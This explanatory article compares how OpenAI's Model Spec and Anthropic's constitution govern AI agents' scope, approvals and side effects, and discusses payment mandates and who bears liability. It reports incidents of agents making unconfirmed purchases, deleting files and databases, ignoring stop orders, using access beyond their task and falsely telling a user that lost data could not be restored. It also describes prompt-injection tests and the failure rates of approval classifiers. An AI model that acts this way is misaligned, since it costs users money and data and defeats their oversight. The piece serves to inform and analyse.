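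In the email clean-up example, a user gives the agent a clear but risky instruction to unsubscribe from newsletters the user doesn't read and delete promotional emails from the last six months. OpenAI treats it as a violation if the agent simply starts. The agent should offer to list newsletters that have gone unopened for months before unsubscribing, and to archive the promotional emails so the user can recover them. It should also ask whether the user would prefer something else.

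The agent has to guess which emails count as "newsletters I don't read." Unopened emails are decent evidence, though a user may read a newsletter in the preview pane without opening it, or keep a shop's emails for the receipts. Reading the agent's list takes the user a minute, and the unwanted emails still take up space, but showing the list can prevent a mistake that would take much longer to repair.

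OpenAI does not want this caution everywhere. The model should assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid asking trivial questions. But if an instruction seems out of line with the user's goal, if the user may have mistyped (by leaving out a "not", for example), or if it is unclear where an instruction came from, the model should ask before doing anything that could cause problems.

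### What changed on 29 October 2026

The current Model Spec groups OpenAI's rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's general reasoning, given in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address and must remain faithful to human intent and oversight.

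The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from the new text in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). According to OpenAI, a model that only follows instructions literally fails in cases its users did not fully anticipate, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces the person's judgment with its own. OpenAI wants the model to point out consequences the user may have missed, such as later regretting an angry email, and then leave the decision to the user.

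Most of the 2025 limits on agents still seem to apply. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French account of the new text, reports that the London example still has its $4,000 ceiling and 24-hour deadline. The agent still may not exceed these limits, even if doing so would serve the user. Infobae, an Argentine news site, summarizes OpenAI's list of changes and mentions no changes to the record, the shutdown timer or the rule on sub-agents, so OpenAI has probably kept those too.

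| Rule for agents | October 2025 | 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the agreed scope, even if leaving it would help the user | Root | Still in force |
| Keep a record of the scope and set a shutdown timer | Root | No reported change |
| Hold sub-agents to the same scope | Root | No reported change, plus a warning against evading limits through delegation |
| Limit side effects and tell the user about them | Root | User |
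| Treat side effects as real during tests | Root | Root |
| Cooperate with people who monitor, correct or stop the model | No separate rule, but evading shutdown was a forbidden goal | Root |

The exception is the rule on side effects, which OpenAI moved from root to user level. Infobae reports that OpenAI also added clearer guidance on authorization and trade-offs. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, compares the new text with the one from August. A side effect now needs explicit and specific permission if it would burden the user much more than the request naturally implies, or harm other people beyond what social norms allow. The model should also explain trade-offs between cost, speed and quality where necessary.

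On paper, a user can now tell an agent to stop being careful about side effects. Someone who writes "delete the promotional emails, I don't need to see a list" has given explicit, specific permission. "Sort out my inbox" is neither explicit nor specific, so the agent should probably still offer a list before deleting anything.

This changes little for a user who gives instructions directly. The 2025 rules already let users decide which side effects they would accept by setting the scope, and in the email example the agent asked whether the user wanted something different. Mowshowitz reports that Opus, one of Anthropic's Claude models, did not consider the move a functional change, given what users could already do, but he says it still makes him sad.

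The change could matter more where an operator stands between OpenAI and the user, because operators can also override user-level defaults. Under the 2025 text, an operator could give its agent a broad scope but could not tell it to ignore proportion, for example to delete records when archiving them would work just as well. Now an explicit instruction might be enough to allow this. The user may never see that instruction, since OpenAI notes that users often do not know what an operator has told the model. It is also unclear whether an operator's permission would count when the user bears the burden.

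The move is consistent with what OpenAI had written before. It reserves root rules for cases where it thinks nearly everyone needs them, and prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the lowest level. In March 2026, OpenAI described its guidance on side effects as a rubric, meaning a list of considerations to weigh against other aims, such as finishing a task quickly. Root rules are mostly fixed prohibitions, so guidance that calls for weighing did not fit well among them. This may be why OpenAI moved it, though that is an inference.

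Mowshowitz's broader objection is that OpenAI's description of the root level has changed for the worse. It now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and protecting the chain of command (OpenAI's name for its system of authority levels), and more on private information and breaking the law. He acknowledges that most of the important rules remain.

OpenAI has also strengthened the rules on human control. At root level, the model must now cooperate when authorized people want to monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and must obey orders to pause a task. It must not hide relevant information or evade monitoring, directly or indirectly. According to 日本時事新聞, the August text already forbade models to make avoiding shutdown a goal but had no separate section on cooperating with oversight.

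The instruction to treat side effects as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or test, also stays at root level. OpenAI's reason is that tests only measure safety properly if the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. An agent could also delete real files because it wrongly believed the computer was simulated. Mowshowitz finds it strange that OpenAI mentions only side effects, since the direct effects of an action are just as real.

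#### The new examples

Clubic describes two new examples involving money. In one, a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee waived "by any means". Customer service explains that only bereaved travellers qualify for an exception. The user's instruction is too vague to authorize a lie, so ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

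In another example, a user allows ChatGPT to pay a supplier's recurring invoices of less than $5,000 without asking. One month the supplier's bank details change. ChatGPT should stop, even though the payment is within the limit, because a change of bank details is a common sign of fraud. The agent therefore doesn't have permission to do everything within its scope, and it has to notice when circumstances have changed so much that the user would probably want to know.

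Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers for several reasons at once, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in hard cases. The flight fee is one such example, since inventing a death is dishonest whatever the scope of the task. The invoice example is more useful but still contains an obvious warning sign. In a harder version, the bank details would stay the same, but a supplier that normally charges $3,700 would send a bill for $4,900. The increase could be a price rise or a mistake, and an agent that stopped for every unusual bill would defeat the purpose of the permission.

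### Anthropic's reliance on judgment

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, covers most of the same topics, but mainly by describing how Anthropic hopes Claude will think. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, operators and users, whom Anthropic calls Claude's principals. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though not strictly, and users keep some protections that operators can't remove. Claude should treat an operator's instruction roughly as a new employee treats a manager's, and follow it without being told the reason unless it seems harmful.

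As in the Model Spec, instructions in emails, web pages and tool results are information for Claude to consider, with no authority of their own. Similarly, Anthropic says that if another agent relays an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone else gave approval. Claude should check that report against other available information before doing anything harmful or irrevocable.

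Anthropic describes the limits of a task by what a conscientious professional would do in Claude's position. Such a person does what the client has asked and authorized, takes care with the access the client has given them, and raises concerns but lets the client decide. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid high-stakes actions that its principals have forbidden or would forbid if asked.

That last test covers actions that nobody thought to mention, which a fixed list of permissions may not. But it requires Claude to guess what the principal would say, and a bad guess about the user's wishes is often what causes the mistake. An agent that wrongly concludes that its user wants forty cartridges will also conclude that the user would approve of buying them.

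Anthropic gives similar advice on irreversible steps. On a long task, waiting for a person to answer can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question while it continues with something else or making choices that are easy to undo. Destructive actions call for special caution, and a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

When Claude runs into an obstacle, such as a denied permission or a test that keeps failing, Anthropic also wants it to be suspicious of any reasoning that conveniently leads to the conclusion that a safeguard does not apply. Claude can always report that it sees no way to do the task as specified. This advice would probably lead to the same result in the Model Spec's flight-fee example.

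Claude has a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, but none concerns ordinary spending or deleted files. The constitution requires no record and sets no maximum cost or shutdown timer. Claude might propose a $4,000 budget for the London trip because a good travel agent would, but Anthropic does not require it to. If the user had mentioned a budget of "about $4,000" and the total came to $4,085, Claude could reasonably book the trip or ask first.

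Anthropic prefers judgment because rules often fail to anticipate the situations in which people apply them. It grants that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. The second advantage matters a great deal to a user who has lost money, because anyone can see that $4,085 is more than $4,000, but it is much harder to show that an agent weighed the user's interests badly. Even if the user can't enforce a rule, a violation shows that the agent did something OpenAI did not intend.

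Observers disagree about whether the two companies are converging. The Singapore broadcaster CNA reports that OpenAI's reorganization around values echoes Anthropic's approach. Mowshowitz thinks the contrast has, if anything, widened. He sees the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue, and he regrets that OpenAI has dropped sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. He seems to be right about agents, at least, since OpenAI has kept the fixed budget and the ban on acting outside the scope.

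OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual in publishing so much about how their agents should behave. Google's public guidelines for its Gemini app mainly describe harmful content the app should avoid producing. xAI has published some of the standing instructions it gives Grok, but these are much shorter than OpenAI's or Anthropic's document and don't include general rules on spending, access or irreversible actions.

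### How well models keep to these limits

Public evidence is limited, and the published figures do not cover agents. In OpenAI's published results from its Model Spec Evals scenarios, earlier models that reason before answering complied clearly more often than earlier models that don't. Later GPT-5 models all scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. OpenAI believes its models have actually improved over time, though part of the measured improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

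The set gives each rule only a few scenarios, so a rule that rarely matters can count as much as one that matters every day. A score of 85 therefore does not mean that a model breaks the rules 15 per cent of the time in ordinary use. More importantly for agents, the scenarios cover only text conversations, so the published scores do not measure how often an agent exceeds its budget or deletes something it should have archived. OpenAI plans to add scenarios in which the model acts.

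In late September 2026, Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The results are private, and the report gives no failure rate that outsiders could compare with other models. The decision suggests that OpenAI treats staying in scope as a condition for release, at least for its most capable models.

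It also shows that training had not made models follow the rule reliably. Models usually lag the Model Spec by three months or less, but by then it had banned out-of-scope actions for eleven months. Newer models do not necessarily follow the rule better, because a more capable model can find more ways to finish a task, and some of them will be outside the scope.

OpenAI has also disclosed failures by agents it was already running. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first six cases published under the company's new disclosure framework. CNA links the closer scrutiny of OpenAI to an agent that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Disclosed incidents show what can go wrong, but we can't tell how often without knowing how many tasks went well.

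When OpenAI published its new Model Spec on 29 October 2026, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the document. CNA reports that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help the models absorb the spec's principles. The gap matters to users because OpenAI updated its Service Terms fifteen days later, and Section 14 has no exception for an agent that does not follow the Model Spec.

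## Does approving an action make the user responsible for it?

The Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution treat asking the user to confirm a risky step as a precaution. Under the user terms, the user's confirmation is also evidence that they agreed.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's terms make responsibility depend on approval. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, the user is responsible for "all Actions", approved or not. Under Section 14 of OpenAI's Service Terms, the user is responsible for whatever an agent does on their behalf. Approval still matters because it weakens the user's arguments in a later dispute. If an agent buys forty cartridges when its user asked for four, the user can argue that the purchase wasn't on their behalf, since OpenAI doesn't define that phrase. That argument will be hard to make to OpenAI, the shop or the card issuer if the user approved a screen showing forty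 cartridges.

### Approving a purchase

Each approval in ChatGPT Wallet creates a record of what the user authorized the agent to buy, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). The record covers the payment, but OpenAI warns that an approved payment does not always mean the shop has accepted the order, Hindustan Times reports. Shops' fraud systems may mistake a legitimate agent for a malicious bot and decline or cancel the purchase, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026).

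The value of the approval depends on what the screen shows. In the earlier example of a cottage booked for July instead of June, the user would have a fair chance to catch the mistake if the screen read "cottage, 1–8 July", but not if it read "cottage, seven nights".

The agent can also let the user complete the payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by agents, allows this. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* notes that an ordinary online checkout is often enough when the user approves the final basket. The shop, wallet or bank can also interrupt a purchase with a security check that the user must complete somewhere the agent does not control, such as a banking app.

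Payment companies are preparing to let agents make purchases with fewer interruptions. In June 2026, Visa and OpenAI announced that users would be able to set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, so that agents could eventually buy things without a manual checkout each time (Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026)). Visa also describes thresholds that trigger a request for approval. A user could let an agent spend up to $50 on its own and require confirmation above that. If the agent then bought a $30 cartridge, the user would have approved the spending rule but not the specific purchase.

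### Permission modes for coding agents

A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in a day, so approving each one soon becomes a burden for the user. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users now have several ways to reduce these requests.

| Mode | What happens before a risky command runs | Who approves it |
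|---|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code shows the command and waits | The user, one command at a time |
| Allow rule | The command runs if it matches a rule the user has set | The user, in advance and by category |
| Auto | A second AI model allows or blocks the command | Anthropic's software |
| Bypass | The command runs | Nobody, beyond the user's general permission |

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has two comparable settings, called Auto-review and Full Access.

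Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how automatic approval works. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check, because the user can review the edits later. A second model, called a classifier, decides whether to allow most other actions. It sees the user's messages and Claude's commands but not Claude's explanations, so Claude cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action.

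Claude Code's classifier treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate versions of the same code) does not authorize a mass deletion, and the classifier treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. This is similar to the Model Spec's requirement of explicit and specific permission for burdensome side effects, except that a separate program applies the test instead of the agent. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

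Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already set another default kept it, and anyone can switch back.

### How carefully do people approve?

Anthropic justified the change with data on how people respond to permission prompts. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from 93 per cent in an earlier Anthropic figure. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and the high rate does not by itself prove carelessness. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. That suggests people read the plans, though a plan also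 gives them more to disagree with.

Anthropic also tested carelessness more directly by hiring 1,053 testers, through a research vendor, for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers caught six of the commands that the classifier allowed, and both missed the other 110.

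The testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code, and people protecting their own files might check more carefully. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, although not on what, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. The low stakes don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were equally low at the start. But testers who reached fifty prompts may have been faster clickers from the start.

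Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use when it examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

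Anthropic's experiment supports the warning about habitual approval in OpenAI's Model Spec. The Model Spec's remedy, agreeing on a scope first, resembles the plans that Claude Code users reject fairly often. Asking a user one good question at the start may therefore protect them better than asking many small ones along the way.

Many users avoid being asked to approve individual actions. By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Almost half of command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allow any program written in Python or another language, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing everything.

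An Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users ran Claude Code with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent, as Blockchain News reports. The experienced users also interrupted Claude in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Some of them may have stopped approving each step and instead watched the work, stepping in when something looked wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Greek Courier's repost of the study, includes the caveat that manual approval was the default. Part of the increase in automatic approval may therefore come from users changing the settings to what they had wanted from the start.

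### What a signed payment mandate proves

A purchase needs fewer approvals than a coding session, but the approval has to convince a shop and a bank that were not there when the user gave it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates for this, which are digital documents signed with a cryptographic key. Version 0.2 has a Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods, and a Payment Mandate, which covers the money. If the user is present, buying four ink cartridges for $120 works roughly like this:

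1. The agent fills the basket, and the shop signs a digital copy of the checkout.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a confirmation screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved.
3. The user reviews the basket on that screen and approves it, for example with a fingerprint that unlocks a signing key on the phone.
4. The company that holds the user's card details checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment credential, such as a substitute card number.
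5. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate against the checkout it signed. Its payment processor checks that the credential is meant for this purchase and takes the payment.
6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, which record whether they accepted or rejected the mandates.

Both mandates contain a hash of the checkout, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the quantity, the code no longer matches, so an agent can't get the user's approval for four cartridges and then use it to buy forty.

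The shop sees the goods and the user's approval, while the bank and card network see less. PayPal describes the Payment Mandate in AP2's first version as a minimal credential, which shows the bank and network that an agent took part and whether the user was present. If the user disputes the purchase, the shop can produce the signed basket as evidence.

Under AP2, if the user is away, they sign "open" mandates in advance that set conditions instead of listing a finished basket. The conditions can include a budget, permitted shops, a range of dates and a maximum number of purchases, according to Eco's *AP2 protocol explained*. When the agent finds a basket that fits, it signs the final mandates with its own key, which the user's mandate must name. The shop and the card side then use ordinary code to check that the conditions are met. If the shop finds the conditions too vague, it can make the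 user come back and confirm.

ChatGPT Wallet currently covers only purchases that the user approves one by one. The Paypers reports that banks and card networks still evaluate each transaction themselves, so a recorded approval does not oblige them to accept it.

#### When the agent picks the wrong item

The first version of the protocol, AP2 v0.1, includes a table of common disputes and the evidence relevant to each. In one, the user approves a basket containing the wrong item, such as blue shoes instead of red, and the evidence is the signed basket showing the blue shoes. In another, the agent buys something that breaks the user's advance instructions, and the evidence is the mismatch between those instructions and the basket.

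Suppose the agent puts forty cartridges in the basket, for $1,200. If the user is present and signs, the mandate proves that the trusted surface received a basket of forty and that the user approved it, but not that the user read the number. If the user is away and has signed an open mandate with a $150 limit, the shop and the card side should both refuse the order. If they accept it anyway, the documents show that it exceeded the user's permission.

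The hardest case is an open mandate with a $1,500 limit and no limit on quantity. An order for forty items would satisfy every condition, so the documents would make the mistake look authorized. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, distinguishes authorization to spend from authorization to judge.

A mandate also records the user's request as the agent understood it, and AP2 doesn't specify how the agent should work out what the user wants. If the agent mistakes "four" for "forty", it will write forty into the mandate's conditions, and the user may sign them. The original conversation would show the mistake, but the dispute rules rely on mandates and receipts.

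AP2 v0.1 calls its table a guide and leaves liability to each payment network's own contracts. Its general principle is that a user, merchant or issuer (the bank that issued the card) should be accountable in the vast majority of cases, and an AI agent only if it got an important decision wrong. An agent cannot pay, so the company behind it would presumably have to be liable in those cases. Choosing forty cartridges instead of four seems to fit this exception, but a shop or bank could reply that the user signed the basket.

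### If the user understood what they approved

Suppose the agent reports that the cottage is taken in the first week of June and suggests July. The screen shows the July dates, the $3,800 price and the no-refund condition, and the user reads them all and approves. The case for holding the user responsible is strong, because they knew the facts that mattered and could have stopped the booking. The agent also followed the Model Spec by raising the change before acting.

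The user might still object that the cottage was free in June and the agent had misread the calendar. The approval would then rest on a false statement from OpenAI's product. The payment record would not reveal this, because it doesn't include the user's reason for the purchase. OpenAI could reply that its terms require users to check output before relying on it, and that the user could have opened the rental site. That reply is reasonable for one booking, but less so if the user has to repeat all of the agent's research.

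A user may also fail to understand an approval screen that leaves nothing out. Someone who can't program may see the exact shell command that will erase a folder and not know what it does. The case for holding users responsible for actions they approve is strongest when the screen describes the consequences in terms they can understand.

### If the user approved out of habit

Suppose Claude Code's sixtieth approval prompt of the afternoon is for a command that deletes a client's records, and the user clicks "approve" without reading it. The user could have prevented the loss by slowing down, working on a copy of the records, or writing narrow allow rules so that only unusual commands needed approval. Holding them responsible also gives other users a reason to read what they approve. Under OpenAI's terms, an unread approval could count against the user both as evidence of consent and as a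 failure of the oversight the terms require.

But the AI company decides how often the agent asks and what the prompts look like. Anthropic acknowledges that permission prompts place the burden of review on users, and in its own experiment, people missed about six out of seven dangerous commands. A company that knows this has a weak basis for treating a user's approval as a considered decision.

The user's excuse is stronger against the AI company than against a shop. The shop did not design the approval screen, cannot tell a careful approval from a careless one, and may already have sent the goods, so it has good reason to rely on a fingerprint. Anthropic's data also comes from coding, and a shopper may read the screen more carefully before approving a $3,800 charge to their card. Shoppers could become less careful if they start approving several small purchases a day.

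### If nobody approved the action

A user who turns on bypass mode does so deliberately. The command that starts Claude Code in this mode includes the word "dangerously", so the user can hardly claim to have expected no risk. But the user has agreed only that the agent need not ask before acting. Someone who lets an agent run commands freely to fix a website, for example, has not asked it to delete the customer database. Similarly, in the Model Spec's invoice example, permission to pay without asking does not extend to changed bank details.

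The danger of this choice also depends on the model, which the AI company controls. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack coding agents through prompt injection. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19 per cent of the time in Full Access mode and about 6 per cent of the time in Auto-review mode. Against Anthropic's latest models, they succeeded an average of 0.09 per cent of the time in bypass mode, and none of the 720 attempts worked in auto mode. These figures may not reflect the current products, because OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results and the test left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools.

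Auto mode raises a different problem because Anthropic chose it for many subscribers. There are still good arguments for holding the user responsible. Anthropic notifies users of the change, lets them switch back with a keystroke and advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If its experiment is right, auto mode is also safer than manual approval for the typical user. But users who read every prompt may be worse off, and Anthropic called the switch "arguably a regression" for them in its earlier article.

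But control has moved from the user to Anthropic's classifier, which sometimes misjudges what the user has agreed to. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier allowed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated an instruction to clean up some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

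Anthropic's consumer terms still make the subscriber responsible if a similar mistake deletes their files. But no person approved the deletion, and Anthropic's best evidence of consent may be that the subscriber left a default setting unchanged.

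## What happens when neither the user nor the specification covered the action?

A deletion that slips past Claude Code's classifier is one way for an agent to do something its user never authorized. Customers have reported several others since early 2025. Sorted by what failed, unauthorized actions fall into five groups:

- The user did not mention the action, and the agent broke a rule that the company had set for it.
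- The user authorized the goal but not the means.
- A prompt injection supplied the instruction.
- A long-running agent, or a sub-agent working for it, drifted from the task.
- No specific rule fitted, and the agent relied on its own judgment.

Some incidents belong in more than one group. Most of the accounts come from customers, and several include an apology or explanation that the agent wrote afterwards. These statements are weak evidence of the cause, because a language model will write a plausible reason on request whether or not it matches what happened.

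### The agent broke a rule its user never mentioned

In February 2025 a Washington Post journalist tested Operator, an early OpenAI agent that worked through its own web browser. In his account, which the NZ Herald reprinted, he asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He logged it in to grocery delivery services so it could search them, without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, and he said it could add more eggs to check the final price.

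Operator switched to Instacart. While the journalist was away from his computer, it bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and the tip, delivery and other fees brought the total to $31.43. He found out from an alert on his phone. Operator reported a total of $19.68, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees.

The journalist had authorized a search and, at most, adding items to the basket. He had neither allowed nor forbidden a purchase, but OpenAI's rules required Operator to ask for confirmation before any "significant" or irreversible action, including a purchase. OpenAI admitted that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and said it was working on stricter confirmation requirements. The journalist mentions no refund, so he seems to have paid for the eggs.

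OpenAI wrote Section 14 of its Service Terms long after the egg purchase. If it had applied, the dispute would have been about whether the purchase was a transaction made "on your behalf". The liability cap would not have mattered, since $31.43 is well below even the $100 minimum. The journalist would still have needed a legal basis for a claim, and few people would go to arbitration over so little money.

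OpenAI has since added a security check to ChatGPT Wallet that the user must pass before a dot can pay, so confirmation there no longer depends on the model, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). But the wallet would not have stopped Operator's purchase, which used a card saved at Instacart. The wallet's terms apply only "if you are paying using ChatGPT Wallet", which implies that dots may pay in other ways. A user who logs an agent in to a shop with a saved card still depends on the model to ask before buying, unless the shop runs its own check.

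A user whose agent buys the wrong thing is unlikely to get help from the bank. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares the agent to a person who borrows a credit card and makes the wrong purchase. The bank treats that purchase as authorized because the cardholder handed over the card. Kiplinger says American Express is the only card provider that currently protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. In the same article, Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity company Nametag, recommends giving an agent read-only access or a separate account with a small balance.

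These losses may soon become more common. Shopping is already a top activity on Muse, Meta's agent app with more than 10 million users, according to Perez in *ChatGPT's new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you*.

### The user authorized the goal but not the means

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a year of his constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus, according to *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026). Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox.

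Baude had authorized changes to his files, but renumbering pages doesn't require deleting files. Anthropic's constitution covers the deletion only in general terms, under which Claude should take special care before destructive steps. If Baude used an individual subscription, the consumer terms made him responsible for "all Actions", including the deletion. He avoided a permanent loss only because another company had kept copies.

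In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software he used to analyze stock-options data, and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The last job was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project used for testing. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to other locations on the computer, in this case the developer's live files.

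The existing script could not refresh the mirror, so Claude Code wrote a new cleanup script. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* explains that the new script protected links at the top level but not those in the folders below. It followed the unprotected links and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. About 7,300 of them were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 were live files. The script also destroyed much of the project's Git data, the stored history that normally lets a developer restore earlier versions.

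Claude Code seems to have written a faulty script while trying to clean up the copy, so it may not have deliberately disobeyed the developer. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly distinguishes misaligned goals, such as deleting every file when a user asks for a tidier desktop, from execution errors, where the model understands the task but carries it out badly. A rule against touching the originals does little to prevent an execution error, because the agent breaks the rule by mistake. Precautions work better. A trial run that listed the files without deleting them would have shown more than seven times the expected number.

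The account comes from a single Reddit post that no longer exists. In an archived copy, the developer admitted that he had not been using GitHub or a similar service properly, so he had no remote backup. Most people who replied blamed him. TechRadar's articles describe other users' advice on recovering the files but mention no offer from Anthropic.

### A prompt injection supplied the instruction

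Well-documented losses among ordinary customers are harder to find for prompt injection than for the agent's own mistakes. The attacks can work, as Trajectory Labs demonstrated in security tests on coding agents. Customer cases may be scarce partly because they are hard to recognize. If hidden text on a web page makes an agent forward a private email, the user may never find out, or may blame a malfunction.

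The Model Spec includes a more difficult example than a stray instruction in an article. A user asks the agent to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki. An attacker has altered the page, which now tells readers to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator access. The user did tell the agent to follow the page, so the agent would not simply be obeying a stranger. OpenAI wants the agent to notice that the steps weaken security and to ask before carrying them out.

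If the agent follows the instructions anyway, the user has authorized their source but not the instructions themselves. The attacker caused the harm but is unlikely to pay for it, so the company whose accounts are now open would bear the loss first.

Under its consumer terms, Anthropic accepts no responsibility for loss arising from third-party content, which users rely on at their own risk. The terms also make such content the responsibility of "the person or entity that provides it to our Services". For a poisoned web page, that could mean the attacker who wrote the text or the user whose agent fetched it. The clause was probably written with uploaded files in mind, and it doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent browses.

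### The agent drifted from the task

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave an assistant called OpenClaw access to her main Gmail account after it had worked well on a test account. It began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and continued despite her orders to stop, according to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*. Her orders were enough to show that the agent had gone too far, without reference to any company's specification.

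An agent can lose an instruction during a long task even though no one withdrew it. OpenAI's Model Spec notes that a ChatGPT conversation may grow too long for the model to process in full. The software then cuts part of it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant information, and the user may not know what is missing. If the missing part includes "don't delete anything without asking", the agent will continue the task without that limit. The same can happen when an agent hands work to a sub-agent and leaves out one of the user's conditions.

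The best-known case in this group may not be drift. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a platform for writing and running software. He had worked with it for nine days, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent then deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reports. This happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to the live system. Lemkin had also given the agent a standing instruction to show him all proposed changes first, according to SFist (2025).

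An agent can lose track of an instruction over nine days, but the reports don't establish that this happened. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", which explains little. Lemkin's instructions covered the deletion exactly, so neither he nor the rules had left a gap, but the agent didn't follow the instructions.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. Fortune reports that he restored it himself, while Fast Company credits Replit with the recovery. He later told Fortune that he would not have relied on the agent's statement if he had better understood how these systems behave. If he had kept believing it, the data could have been lost permanently. Under terms like Anthropic's, the user would be responsible for the deletion as an Action and could not rely on the agent's false statement without checking it.

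Replit did more than its competitors did in most of the other cases. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised to refund Lemkin "for the trouble", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. He also promised an investigation. Replit began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, improved its restore function and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation matters most because it works even if the agent forgets a freeze.

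### No specific rule fitted

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inside Cursor, a coding tool made by another company. It hit a problem with a password or key and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

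PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. He had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. Railway's system deleted the data in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The backups were on the same volume and were deleted too, which left PocketOS with a usable copy that was three months old.

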